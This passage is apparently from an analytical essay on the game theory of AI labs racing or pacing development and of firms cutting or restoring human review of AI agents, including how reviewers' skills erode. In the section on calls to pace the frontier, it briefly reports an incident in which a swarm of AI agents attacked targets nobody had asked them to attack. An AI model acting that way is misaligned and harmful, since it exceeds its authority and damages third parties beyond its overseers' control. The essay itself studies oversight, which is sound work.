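Developers usually have internal models more capable than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and releasing it. They assume that before release the rival can't see the new model, and that it brings no profit and no risk. A firm that secretly races during the lag then gains a lead that its rival can never close by racing in response.

The longest lag at which pacing survives depends on the hazard. With the same values as before, the paper's formula gives these limits, in units of the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

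| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 or more | Any lag |

Near the lower cutoff, even brief secrecy is enough to break restraint. Above the upper cutoff, firms pace for their own protection and secrecy doesn't matter. Between the two, both firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, an organisation that assesses AI models, could reveal this progress.

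### From development speed to human review

The firms in this model choose how fast to build AI, not how much of its work people check, and two differences limit how far the results apply to human review.

The first difference is who suffers from a failure. The shared disaster gives a leading firm a selfish reason to protect its rival, but most oversight failures don't. If an unreviewed agent deletes a customer's database, the damage falls on the customer and the firm that cut review, while the rival may win the contract. A firm acting alone can therefore justify careful review more easily, because review prevents its own failures whatever other firms do. But its rival has less reason to show restraint in return. The assumption of a shared disaster fits better where one firm's accident would turn customers or regulators against AI agents in general.

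The other difference is that cuts in review are harder to detect. Rivals see a hidden model when its developer releases it, but no such event reveals a cut in review. They may learn of it only through an accident, a leak or a departing employee. If they have a probability q of discovering a cut in each round, the grim trigger sustains restraint in the running example only if the discount factor is at least 3/(3 + 2q). This threshold is 0.6 if discovery is certain, 0.94 if q is 10% and 0.99 if q is 2%. Where rivals discover cuts mainly through accidents, q falls as agents become more reliable, because more reliable agents cause fewer accidents.

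The lesson about low risk also applies when firms interact repeatedly. When firms profit from cutting review together, as in the case where each earns 11, retaliation can't protect outsiders from the harm, and only someone with power over both firms can.

### The calls to pace the frontier

In 2026 leading developers began to discuss restraint in public. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summarized their position in July as being that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no single company could risk slowing down alone. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief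 scientists of OpenAI and Meta. As the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they were asking for preparation for coordination and did not call for a change in the current pace.

In September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in the incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. His plan has three steps:

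- Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

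Anthropic committed only to the first step, without waiting for others. That step addresses the problem of hidden models, because evaluators inside a company could notice a secret acceleration long before a release. But to deter rivals from racing, the evaluators' findings would have to reach them, and rivals would have to be willing to respond. The commitment also covers only Anthropic, so if rivals don't let evaluators in, Anthropic reveals its own conduct without learning theirs.

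Amodei expects coordinated pacing to give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. But in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, and the leader gives up its lead. Companies that trail Anthropic might accept that strategy, but they have less reason to accept a limit that keeps every company in its current position.

Leaders of rival companies welcomed the proposal. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment of agreement but saw other forces still pushing for acceleration. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a critical post, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But it doubts that an industry can police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public. A companion post,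 *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), also objects to Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. It argues that banks heed their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas METR has no such power behind it and better monitoring alone can't supply it.

Competition law complicates the second step. The threat that keeps two firms at full review can also keep their prices high, so courts and regulators have reason to distrust agreements between rivals to hold back. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US law against such agreements. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI, basing their case on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would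 need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. The suit shows the legal risk of speaking openly about restraint, though it does not prove that any agreement exists.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have several ways to work together on safety under existing law, with varying degrees of legal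 protection. If he is right, firms could agree on some safety measures now, even if a joint limit on the pace of development has to wait for a change in the law.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At its launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, so the accord differs from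 a pact to slow down.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on the first ones at a meeting with the government's AI task force, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

| Date | What each company committed to | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether a team exists |
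| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether an auditor is in place |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for introducing internal controls | Which controls the company plans, and when |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the company says it has standards |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the committee has met |

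The last column depends on companies announcing what they have done. If they do, shared deadlines would help companies avoid misreading their rivals, because a company that missed one would stand out. But a company can meet every deadline in the table without showing how well its controls work. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the arrangement and asks who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, since her company sells accredited AI assurance.

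The task force has also told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). These reports could reveal failures that companies would otherwise keep to themselves. But they go to the government first, and rivals can respond only to what the government or the company makes public.

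Enforcement remains the weakest part of the pledges. They are voluntary, so a company that breaks one risks its reputation and its standing with the administration but faces no legal penalty under the pledge itself. Its rivals could retaliate by relaxing their own controls, but this would deter a breach only if the company expected their lower standards to hurt it. Such retaliation would also leave the public less protected.

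The accord also does not cover most decisions about human review. Its planned controls concern the alignment of the signatories' models and are meant to stop those models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Banks and software firms that deploy the same models as agents have not signed the accord.

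## How the cost of restoring oversight makes a lapse last

So far, firms A and B could return to full review for free. Now suppose a firm pays a one-off cost F each time it returns, to hire and train reviewers or rebuild their tools. Cutting review still costs nothing. Lost skill, sunk investment, lock-in and shifted norms could each make F large. Profits per round are still 10 each if both firms keep full review, 8 each if both cut it, and 13 for a firm that cuts alone while its rival earns 6. The discount factor is 0.8, above the 0.6 that the grim trigger requires.

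### After both firms have lapsed

Suppose a price war leaves both firms so short of cash that they cut review, and then the price war ends. If both stay at low review, each earns 8 a round, which is worth 8/(1 − 0.8) = 40 today. If both restore full review, each earns 10 a round, which is worth 50 today, minus the cost F of restoring it. So both gain from restoring review if F is below 10.

But A may do better still by letting B restore its review alone. A then earns 13 for one round, until B sees that A hasn't restored its own review and cuts back again. After that each earns 8 a round, so waiting is worth 13 + 32 = 45 to A. A restores its review only if 50 − F is at least 45, so F can be at most 5.

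| Restoration cost F | Both restore | Rival restores alone | Both stay low | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47 | 45 | 40 | The firms can return to full review |
| 7 | 43 | 45 | 40 | Both would gain from returning, but neither does |
| 12 | 38 | 45 | 40 | Neither wants to return |

The ratchet occurs when F, the cost of restoring full review, is between 5 and 10, or between half and all of one round's profit at full review. At F = 7, two firms that had never lapsed would keep full review, because keeping it is worth 50 and cutting it is worth 45. If a price war had once pushed the same two firms to low review, they would stay there, even with the same customers.

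If F is above 5, restoring oversight one firm at a time doesn't help, because the last firm would earn 50 − F by restoring and 45 by not restoring. Promises don't help either, since each firm would have reason to break its own. If F is below 5, an agreement does help. A firm that restores alone pays F and earns 6 instead of 8, so even when F is small, each firm needs to expect the other to restore too.

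Patience raises both limits on F, the cost of restoring oversight, by the same amount. For a discount factor δ of at least 0.6, both firms gain from restoring oversight if F is below 2/(1 − δ), but each does its part only if F is at most (5δ − 3)/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, the ratchet occurs when F is between 15 and 20, where both firms would gain from restoring oversight but the lapse lasts. The limits always differ by 5, the extra profit a firm makes in one round by letting its rival restore oversight alone. For any given F, enough patience makes a return to oversight possible. At F = 7, a discount factor of 0.84 is sufficient.

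Tsodikovich, Venel and Zseleva (2024) reach a similar conclusion for a much wider class of games in *Folk theorems in repeated games with switching costs*. They prove a version of the folk theorem for sufficiently patient players who lose some payoff when they change their actions.

### Before the first cut

A restoration cost, F, can also deter firms from cutting review. Under a grim trigger, F doesn't enter a firm's calculation of whether to cut, because no firm ever restores review. But when F is above 5, the firms can't agree to restore review after a collapse, which makes the threat of a permanent collapse easier to believe.

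The effect is clearer with a milder punishment. Suppose that after any cut, both firms cut review for one round and then both restore it. With free restoration, this is too weak to deter anyone. With a restoration cost, a firm that cuts first earns 13, then 8, then pays F and earns 10 a round:

13 + 0.8 × 8 + 0.64 × (50 − F) = 51.4 − 0.64F.

Keeping full review is worth 50, so any restoration cost F above about 2.2 deters the cut. The firms must also be willing to restore full review after a cut, which requires F to be at most 5. A restoration cost between those values deters the cut and still lets the firms return to full review if one happens.

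The weak point of this arrangement is B's willingness to punish. After A cuts, B can cut for the punishment round and then pay F to return to full review, which is worth 48 − 0.8F. B can instead stay at full review, earning 6 for that round and paying nothing, which is worth 46 if A still returns on schedule. Once F exceeds 2.5, B does better by not punishing, so A can cut without being punished. The firms could solve this by restarting the punishment whenever one of them skips it, but rivals with only an informal understanding are unlikely to have worked that out.

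Lipman and Wang (2000), in *Switching Costs in Frequently Repeated Games*, found that a small cost for changing actions has two effects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known end. It discourages players from cheating, but also from punishing a cheat. If rounds are short, cooperation can survive when the gain from punishing exceeds the gain from cheating. When cheating gains more, both players defect throughout.

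Full review does not last under the payoffs of A and B, because a firm gains 3 a round by cutting review against a careful rival but only 2 a round by cutting it against a careless one. If any change costs 6, cutting first pays as long as more than two rounds remain, while retaliation pays only if at least three remain. With short enough rounds, a firm can therefore cut between those two points without facing retaliation. Each firm expects this and cuts a little earlier, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. If a careful firm with a careless rival earned 4 instead of 6, retaliation would gain 4 a round and full review could last.

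Switching costs also rule out some arrangements that the standard folk theorem allows. If A and B take turns cutting review, each pays F to restore it every second round, so each one's average profit falls from 9.5 to 9.5 − F/2. At F = 3, this is no better than what each would earn if both cut review permanently. *Switching costs in infinitely repeated games* (Lipman and Wang, 2009) shows that the standard folk theorem fails when the cost of a change is large relative to one round's payoff, even if it is small relative to the payoff from the whole game.

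Oversight may be harder to restore than to cut, since a firm can stop reviewing in a day but may need a year to start again. Most of this literature instead assumes that a change is as easy to reverse as to make.

### Accidental lapses

Firms may also lapse unintentionally, through a budget freeze or the loss of a key team. If the chance of a lapse is 2% a round, the average wait for one is 50 rounds, which is about four years if firms revise their oversight monthly and over twelve if quarterly. The chance of going 100 rounds without a lapse is 13%.

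How long a lapse lasts depends on F, the cost of restoring oversight. If F is 3, the firms can return to full review after the mild punishment, so they spend about 4% of their time below it. If F is 7, the first lapse is permanent. Even when only A has lapsed and B gives it a round to recover, A earns 43 by restoring oversight and 45 by waiting for B to retaliate. Full review can therefore disappear in the long run even if it is the firms' best choice in every round.

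Forgiveness is the usual remedy for mistakes. Wilson and Wu (2016) argue that when bad outcomes are inevitable, punishing a partner within a relationship can work better than ending it, because the two can still return to cooperation. People seem to adapt this way. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that experimental subjects kept cooperating when they saw each other's moves imperfectly, and used more lenient strategies than subjects who saw them perfectly. But leniency works only if the other side can bear the cost of cooperating again.

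### When moves cannot be undone

When the cost of restoring oversight, F, is very high, oversight can only fall. Economists have studied the opposite case more closely. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who each choose a level of cooperation that they can raise but never lower. Disarmament is one of its examples, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed.

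When cooperation is irreversible, players cannot withdraw what they have already given, either to cheat or to punish. Their only threat is to stop increasing their cooperation. Cooperation therefore has to rise in steps, because a player who had already given everything would have nothing left to withhold.

In one of their examples, a player's payoff is the other player's cooperation level minus half the square of its own level. The two players do best together when both cooperate at level 1. At a discount factor of 0.8, the best path on which both cooperate equally starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then 0.56, and approaches 0.8 without reaching it. Near level 1, a further joint increase adds almost nothing to their payoffs, but each player would still gain by skipping its own increase.

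Restoring review in steps can also narrow the ratchet between A and B. Suppose F is 7 and each firm can first restore review for half its work, at half the cost, and that profits at this stage are halfway between those in the original example. After that step, finishing the job is worth 50 − 3.5 = 46.5, and letting the rival finish alone is worth 45, so both finish. The first half-step is worth 9.25 − 3.5 + 0.8 × 46.5 = 42.95, slightly more than the 42.5 from letting the rival start alone. Two half-steps work for any F up to 7.5, whereas a single step works only up to 5, because each firm has already paid half the cost by the second step. This assumes that half a review team is worth about half as much as a whole one. A firm whose reviewers must understand an entire codebase may have no useful halfway point.

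The threat to cut again keeps each firm on this path. In an earlier version of *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 1999), players can lower their cooperation by a fixed percentage each round. This makes cheating more tempting and punishment more severe. When the percentage is small, the effect on punishment is stronger, so players can sustain more cooperation than when they can't lower it at all. A firm may likewise be more willing to start rebuilding its review if it can stop when its rival doesn't follow. Rules that forbade any later cut would remove that protection.

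*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) applies irreversible moves to AI development. In this July model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can never restart, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's September model, described earlier, allows a firm to resume after a pause. Development in the July model carries a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and this risk disappears once both have stopped.

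If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither will go past the point at which it would stop if its rival's technology stayed frozen at the same level. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and want to stop too. But if each firm takes too long to learn that the other has stopped, both may race forever, in which case disaster is certain.

Faster news can also do harm when the firms distrust each other. In a numerical example, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that some firms would never stop, whatever their rival did, and that each unit of time spent racing carries a 63% chance of disaster. If each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, both can stop together as long as news takes more than about 2.3 units to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, each firm prefers to keep racing until it has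 confirmed that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Below about 0.56 units, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

Firms A and B face a problem in restoring review that is similar to the one in the July model, since each would like the other to pay first. But in the July model a firm can't take back its restraint, while here a firm that has cut review may be unable to restore it.

### Hidden choices, unequal costs and more firms

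The limit of 5 assumes that each firm sees the other's choice after one round. If B needs two rounds to notice that A hasn't restored review, waiting is worth 49 to A, and the firms return only if F is at most 1. If B needs three rounds, waiting is worth 52.2, and they don't return even if F is 0. Since outsiders can rarely observe review, this may be the least realistic assumption.

*Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring* (Guéron, 2015) shows that when players cannot reverse their cooperation, even a tiny amount of smooth noise in what they see can make gradual cooperation impossible. *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which irreversibility lowered early contributions to a shared project and made initial gaps between two players last. Imperfect monitoring persistently reduced the pair's contributions.

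Unequal restoration costs make the ratchet more likely because the side with the higher cost can prevent a joint return. Suppose restoring review costs A 2 and B 8. Both would gain from a joint return, but if A restores, B earns 42 by restoring too and 45 by waiting. B therefore waits, and A has no reason to restore alone. If each faced a cost of 5, the total would be the same and both could return. A could bring this about by covering 3 of B's cost, perhaps by sharing its review tools, but A would then gain no more from a joint return than from letting B restore alone.

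Unequal costs of restoring review also weaken deterrence before a lapse. If A cuts review for one round and then restores it, A earns 13 + 0.8 × 48 = 51.4, more than the 50 from keeping it, provided that B doesn't respond. B can't afford to restore review after a cut of its own, so its only possible retaliation is a permanent cut. Making that cut as A restores review is worth 45 to B, while not responding is worth 50, so A can exploit its lower cost of restoring review.

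With more than two firms, a single firm with a high restoration cost may be enough to keep all of them at low review. This happens if that firm wins enough business by keeping review low to make the others cut review again.

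## Loss of reviewers' skill and review capacity

In the example of firms A and B, the cost F of restoring review did not depend on how long ago the firms had cut it. If reviewers lose skill while they are not reviewing, F grows with time. Suppose F is 2 after one round at low review and rises by 1 with each further round. For the first four rounds, F is at most 5 and the firms can return to full review together. After the fifth, each would rather let the other restore review alone, and after the ninth, neither gains even from a joint return. The firms would therefore return to full review after a price war of three rounds, but both would stay at low review after one of six rounds.

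People who hand work to an AI get less practice, so their unaided work can get worse. The AI then looks better by comparison, and they hand over more. Several models from 2026 address when this loop becomes hard to reverse. They mostly describe people who use AI to do a task, not people who check its work, and skill at doing a task may not decline together with skill at checking it.

### The threshold for adopting AI and the threshold for giving it up

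*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population in which each person works either unaided or with AI. Unaided work yields a benefit equal to the worker's skill, which ranges from 0 to 1, while AI-assisted work yields the same fixed benefit for everyone. Skill rises towards 1 with unaided practice and falls towards 0 with reliance on AI. In the base case, if people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, a complete beginner who works unaided reaches 63% of full skill in five weeks.

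At each decision, a person looks at a randomly chosen peer. If one of them uses AI and the other works unaided, the person may copy the peer, with a probability that rises with how much more the peer earns. The probability is 50% if they earn the same and 70% if the peer earns 0.5 more. The person sees what the peer earns, not what they would earn after switching, so an AI user who copies a skilled unaided worker may find that they have lost their own skill.

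In a population of experts, each person earns 1. The first person to try AI earns its benefit, so AI use spreads only if that benefit exceeds 1.

Returning to unaided work is harder than leaving it. In a population that has long relied on AI, a person who gives it up starts with almost no skill. Their skill grows for as long as they persist, but at any decision they may copy a neighbour and go back to AI. Unaided work spreads only if each such person wins over more than one other before giving up. Lambiotte shows that this happens when their skill, averaged over the time they persist, exceeds the benefit of AI. In the base case, the benefit has to fall below about 0.32. At any benefit between 0.32 and 1, experts continue to work unaided while dependent users keep relying on AI, although both have the same tool at the same price. If skill did not erode, both thresholds would be 1.

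The speed of relearning sets the lower threshold. When earnings have little influence on whom people copy, the threshold is approximately

ρ/(1 + ρ),

where ρ is the speed of relearning relative to how often people switch. The base case has ρ = 0.4, which gives 0.29, and doubling the speed of relearning gives 0.44. With the stronger influence of earnings that Lambiotte uses, the figures are 0.32 and 0.49. The speed of erosion does not appear in the formula, because people who have relied on AI for long enough have lost their skill however slowly it went.

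How fast skills erode matters for groups between the two extremes. The table shows how many AI users it takes to tip a group into full dependence when the benefit of AI is 0.6 and skills have adjusted to people's habits. It also shows how long a temporary rise in the benefit, from 0.6 to 1.2, must last to leave the group dependent after it ends.

| Speed of erosion compared with relearning | Share of AI users that tips the group | Length of boost that locks the group in |
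|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 71% | 21 weeks |
| Equally fast | 59% | 16 weeks |
| Twice as fast | 48% | 13 weeks |

The figures in weeks again assume one decision a week. In the simulations behind the last column, people also choose at random in 2% of decisions, since a group of experts would otherwise have no AI user to copy. The cut-off in boost length is sharp. When erosion and relearning are equally fast, every simulated group stayed dependent after a 17-week boost, but none did after a 15-week boost.

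In this model, a temporary boost, such as a period of low AI prices or a rush of orders when speed is unusually profitable, produces a ratchet in the strict sense even with no hiring or retraining costs.

Average skill does not reliably predict whether a group will recover. Lambiotte simulated groups in which 70% of people used AI and average skill was 0.6. Some returned to unaided work and others became fully dependent on AI, based on how skill was divided between AI users and people working unaided. Skill held by someone working unaided counted about three times as much toward recovery as skill held by an AI user, whose skill keeps eroding until they switch back.

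Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, and the people in it only imitate one another, whereas a firm's managers can order everyone to work unaided. With the base-case numbers and an AI benefit of 0.6, staff who start from zero skill would produce more than they did with AI after about 4.6 weeks and make up the lost output after about 11 weeks. If reaching the skill level they reach here in five weeks took two years instead, making up the loss would take about four and a half years. Lambiotte's thresholds therefore fit an unmanaged group better than a firm. A firm's ability to return to unaided work depends on how long relearning takes and whether the firm can sustain the lower output until then.

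### What makes lost skill stay lost

A single learner can fall into this kind of trap without imitating anyone. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates a share of their tasks and raises that share whenever the AI does better than they do alone. Depending on where they start, the learner ends up either fully skilled and working alone or unskilled and delegating everything. In the paper's standard settings, where the AI's skill is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, a learner of equal skill becomes dependent if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the formulas put the threshold for the same learner at 11% or lower. A more capable AI makes dependence more likely and can also make delegating look successful for longer.

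The tipping point disappears if the learner delegates a fixed share of tasks. Someone who always delegates 20% settles at a skill of 0.67 wherever they start. A firm could therefore set the share of unaided work by rule instead of adjusting it to recent performance. However, the model assumes that a learner who keeps practising eventually surpasses the AI. As the AI's skill approaches 1, delegating barely reduces output, and the main loss is the human ability to notice when the AI is wrong.

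In the model from *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), people's output becomes more alike and loses value as more of them use similar AI tools, which works against dependence on AI. High and low AI use can both be stable only if skill loss has a stronger effect than this crowding. If the model gives everyone the average skill, both are stable when the benefit of AI is between 0.33 and 0.92. If it tracks each person's skill, and people keep to one way of working for about as long as skills take to change, the range shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96, because people who work unaided stay more skilled than average and their work keeps more of its value.

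Dependence also becomes reversible if AI users keep enough of their skill. In the second case above, they must keep about 47% of full skill, according to Frigerio and colleagues' formula. But crowding probably matters little in code review, because firms want code to be correct rather than original. Without crowding, the threshold rises to about 97%. Preserving part of reviewers' skill may therefore do less to prevent lock-in than it would in creative work.

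People in these models respond to current results and do not look ahead. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that foresight does not remove the problem. Its decision-maker knows exactly how AI use will erode a worker's skill and chooses how much AI to use. With the settings from one of the paper's illustrations, a tool that is equally useful to novices and experts can raise output by 11% at first. Skill then falls by 12.5%, and output settles 1.6% below where it began. Adopting the tool is still rational for a decision-maker who discounts the future, because the gains come first.

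Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases where AI leaves a worker worse off, over a whole career, than if it had never arrived. This requires a conflict of interest, because a worker who chooses their own level of use can always refuse the tool. In one example, a manager with a three-year horizon sets AI use at 26%, but a worker planning for ten years would choose 14%. The worker's skill settles at about 75% of its potential at the manager's level of use and 86% at the worker's preferred level. The manager would make this choice even without competitors, although competition may shorten a manager's horizon.

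The loss of skill corrects itself if skilled workers get more out of the AI, because a worker who loses skill then gains less from using it, cuts back and recovers. If the AI strongly replaces skill, workers can split into two groups. Those who start above a certain skill level keep practising and reach their full potential, while those below it come to rely on AI completely and lose their skill. Lambiotte's basic model assumes that AI benefits every worker equally, which is a case of replacement. Reviewing an agent's work looks more like the self-correcting case, because the output is worth more to a firm whose reviewers catch the errors. But the firm will cut back on AI only if it notices the errors that weaker reviewers miss.

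Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, argues that lost capacity is hard to rebuild because an organisation with few experienced people left has also lost the mentors and routines that would train new ones, so an hour of practice yields less than it used to. If AI displaces enough independent diagnosis and experiment, capacity can fall so low that it keeps falling after the AI is removed. This result depends on the assumption that a depleted organisation rebuilds less efficiently, and Battu notes that recovery is smooth under the opposite assumption. Even with that assumption, the paper's illustrative numbers imply that an organisation would have to lose about 95% of its full capacity before it could no longer recover.

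The five models differ on when a loss lasts. In the models of Lambiotte and of Frigerio and colleagues, it lasts only if people follow their peers. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, it lasts only if a person follows their own recent results, and in Battu's, only if the organisation has a failing. Caosun and Aral find lasting dependence only when AI replaces skill strongly enough. All five models use illustrative numbers, not estimates from real workplaces.

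### Keeping people in practice as a fallback

A firm that understands these risks may give its workers practice to preserve their skill. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, study how much practice is worthwhile when a firm's AI outperforms its workers but sometimes fails, leaving them to do the job alone. Keeping workers involved, through deeper review or hands-on work, lowers output today because the AI would have done better, but it makes the workers more useful when the AI fails.

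If workers cannot leave, the firm chooses a target level of skill and involves each worker just enough to reach it. It gives the most practice to the least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and whose wages rise least as they improve. It lets workers above the target lose skill until they approach it.

A more reliable AI gives the firm less reason to keep skilled workers as a fallback, because it needs them less often. It also makes their skill harder to preserve, because they see fewer failures to learn from. With the rates of learning and erosion in the paper's illustrations, a worker must take part in 57% of the workflow to keep their skill constant if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. If the firm responds by involving its workers less, the resulting decline is due to the AI's reliability and can happen without competition.

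Worker mobility changes whom a firm trains. Singh and colleagues assume that competing employers pay similar wages, so firms attract staff partly by offering work that builds skill. Among workers below the AI's level, the most skilled value this work most, and involving them reduces output the least. Firms can then shift practice to them from the least skilled workers. If workers respond only weakly to such offers, mobility reduces training, because rivals can hire the people a firm has trained. Competition for staff can therefore raise or lower a firm's review capacity independently of competition for customers.

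In this model, the firm always knows when its AI has failed, but human review exists largely to catch failures that nobody has noticed yet. An engineer who can take over during an outage may not be good at spotting a plausible but wrong change, so a firm could keep enough skilled staff to handle outages and still have weak reviewers.

### Measured losses

The clearest measurement of experienced people losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. According to *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, comparing the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection system with the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence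 interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be small or large.

The study's design does not rule out other explanations. It had no comparison group of centres without AI over the same months, so a change in workload or staffing could have contributed to the decline. Once the system was in routine use, the patients examined without it may also have differed from earlier patients. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after statistical adjustment, but the adjustment can account only for differences that the researchers recorded. Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have lost a habit rather than an ability. A doctor used to on-screen alerts may look less carefully without them, and could recover within days of being told about the lapse.

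The evidence on programmers is more about learning skills than losing them. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without AI help. According to Singh and colleagues, those who relied on AI gained little speed on average and were worse afterwards at reading and debugging code unaided. Caosun and Aral add that participants who delegated the coding learned least, while those who stayed mentally engaged did better, though still worse than people without AI. The experiment shows that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill, but not how fast an experienced engineer loses one.

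The same limit applies to an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), which Singh and colleagues also describe. High school students with an unrestricted AI tutor solved more practice problems, but once the tutor was removed, they scored lower than classmates who had never had it. For a firm, the remedy depends on whether the skill was lost or never learned. A reviewer whose skills have lapsed may need a refresher, while a person who never learned to debug needs the original training.

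Longer studies are harder to interpret. Caosun and Aral cite a year-long study by Ehsan and colleagues (2026), who found that cancer specialists' judgement gradually dulled, an effect they call "intuition rust". *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. The samples had 21, 36 and 23 people, partly different each time, and there was no control group. Respondents' confidence that they could prove an answer correct declined on difficult problems, to 68.1% in the third survey.

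That decline does not establish a loss of skill, because people may have become more realistic about what they could prove. The study's drop in accuracy from 95.2% to 47.8% is between easy and hard problems, not over time. The more useful result is that on the hardest problem, participants' belief that they had the right answer exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. A reviewer with the same overconfidence would approve wrong work without asking for help.

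There is also evidence that tools need not weaken skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' operational and problem-solving skills. The comparison is limited because an agent can take over the whole problem, while a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites studies of programmers and students in which delegating whole tasks to AI reduced conceptual understanding, but some other ways of working with AI preserved learning.

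The ratchet claim depends most on what happens after people stop using AI, which these studies were not designed to test. The colonoscopy comparison covers months in which the AI was still in use. The tutoring experiment found a deficit after the AI was removed, but a single later test cannot show how long it lasted. Hümmer and colleagues say their six-month period was too short to reveal reversals. Frigerio and colleagues cite research that implies cognitive skills have half-lives of weeks to months without practice, but this is also a rate of loss. In Lambiotte's model, the rate of loss determines how easily a group tips, and the rate of relearning determines whether it can return. There is therefore much better evidence so far that skills decline than that they fail to recover.

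### Doing a task and reviewing it

Most of this research tests whether people can do a task alone, but a reviewer has to judge work done by another person or an AI. For example, a programmer has to find one solution that works, while a code reviewer has to understand a solution they didn't choose and notice what is wrong or missing. The two skills draw on much of the same knowledge, but a firm could lose one faster than the other.

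Some of the evidence comes from tasks that resemble reviewing. A doctor's search for an adenoma that no alert has marked is similar to an engineer's search for a bug that no test has caught. Shen and Tamkin found a deficit in reading and debugging, which are also a large part of code review. The results on students' problem-solving are less relevant to reviewers.

Review may preserve skill better than full delegation does, because a reviewer still reads the work. An engineer who stops writing code but studies several agent-written changes a day gets plenty of practice at reading code, while one who approves them after a glance gets very little. The effect of a cut in oversight therefore depends on whether the firm reviews fewer changes or spends less time on each. Reviewers who check fewer changes with the same care still practise properly, though less often, but those who have to check every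 change in less time may lose skill.

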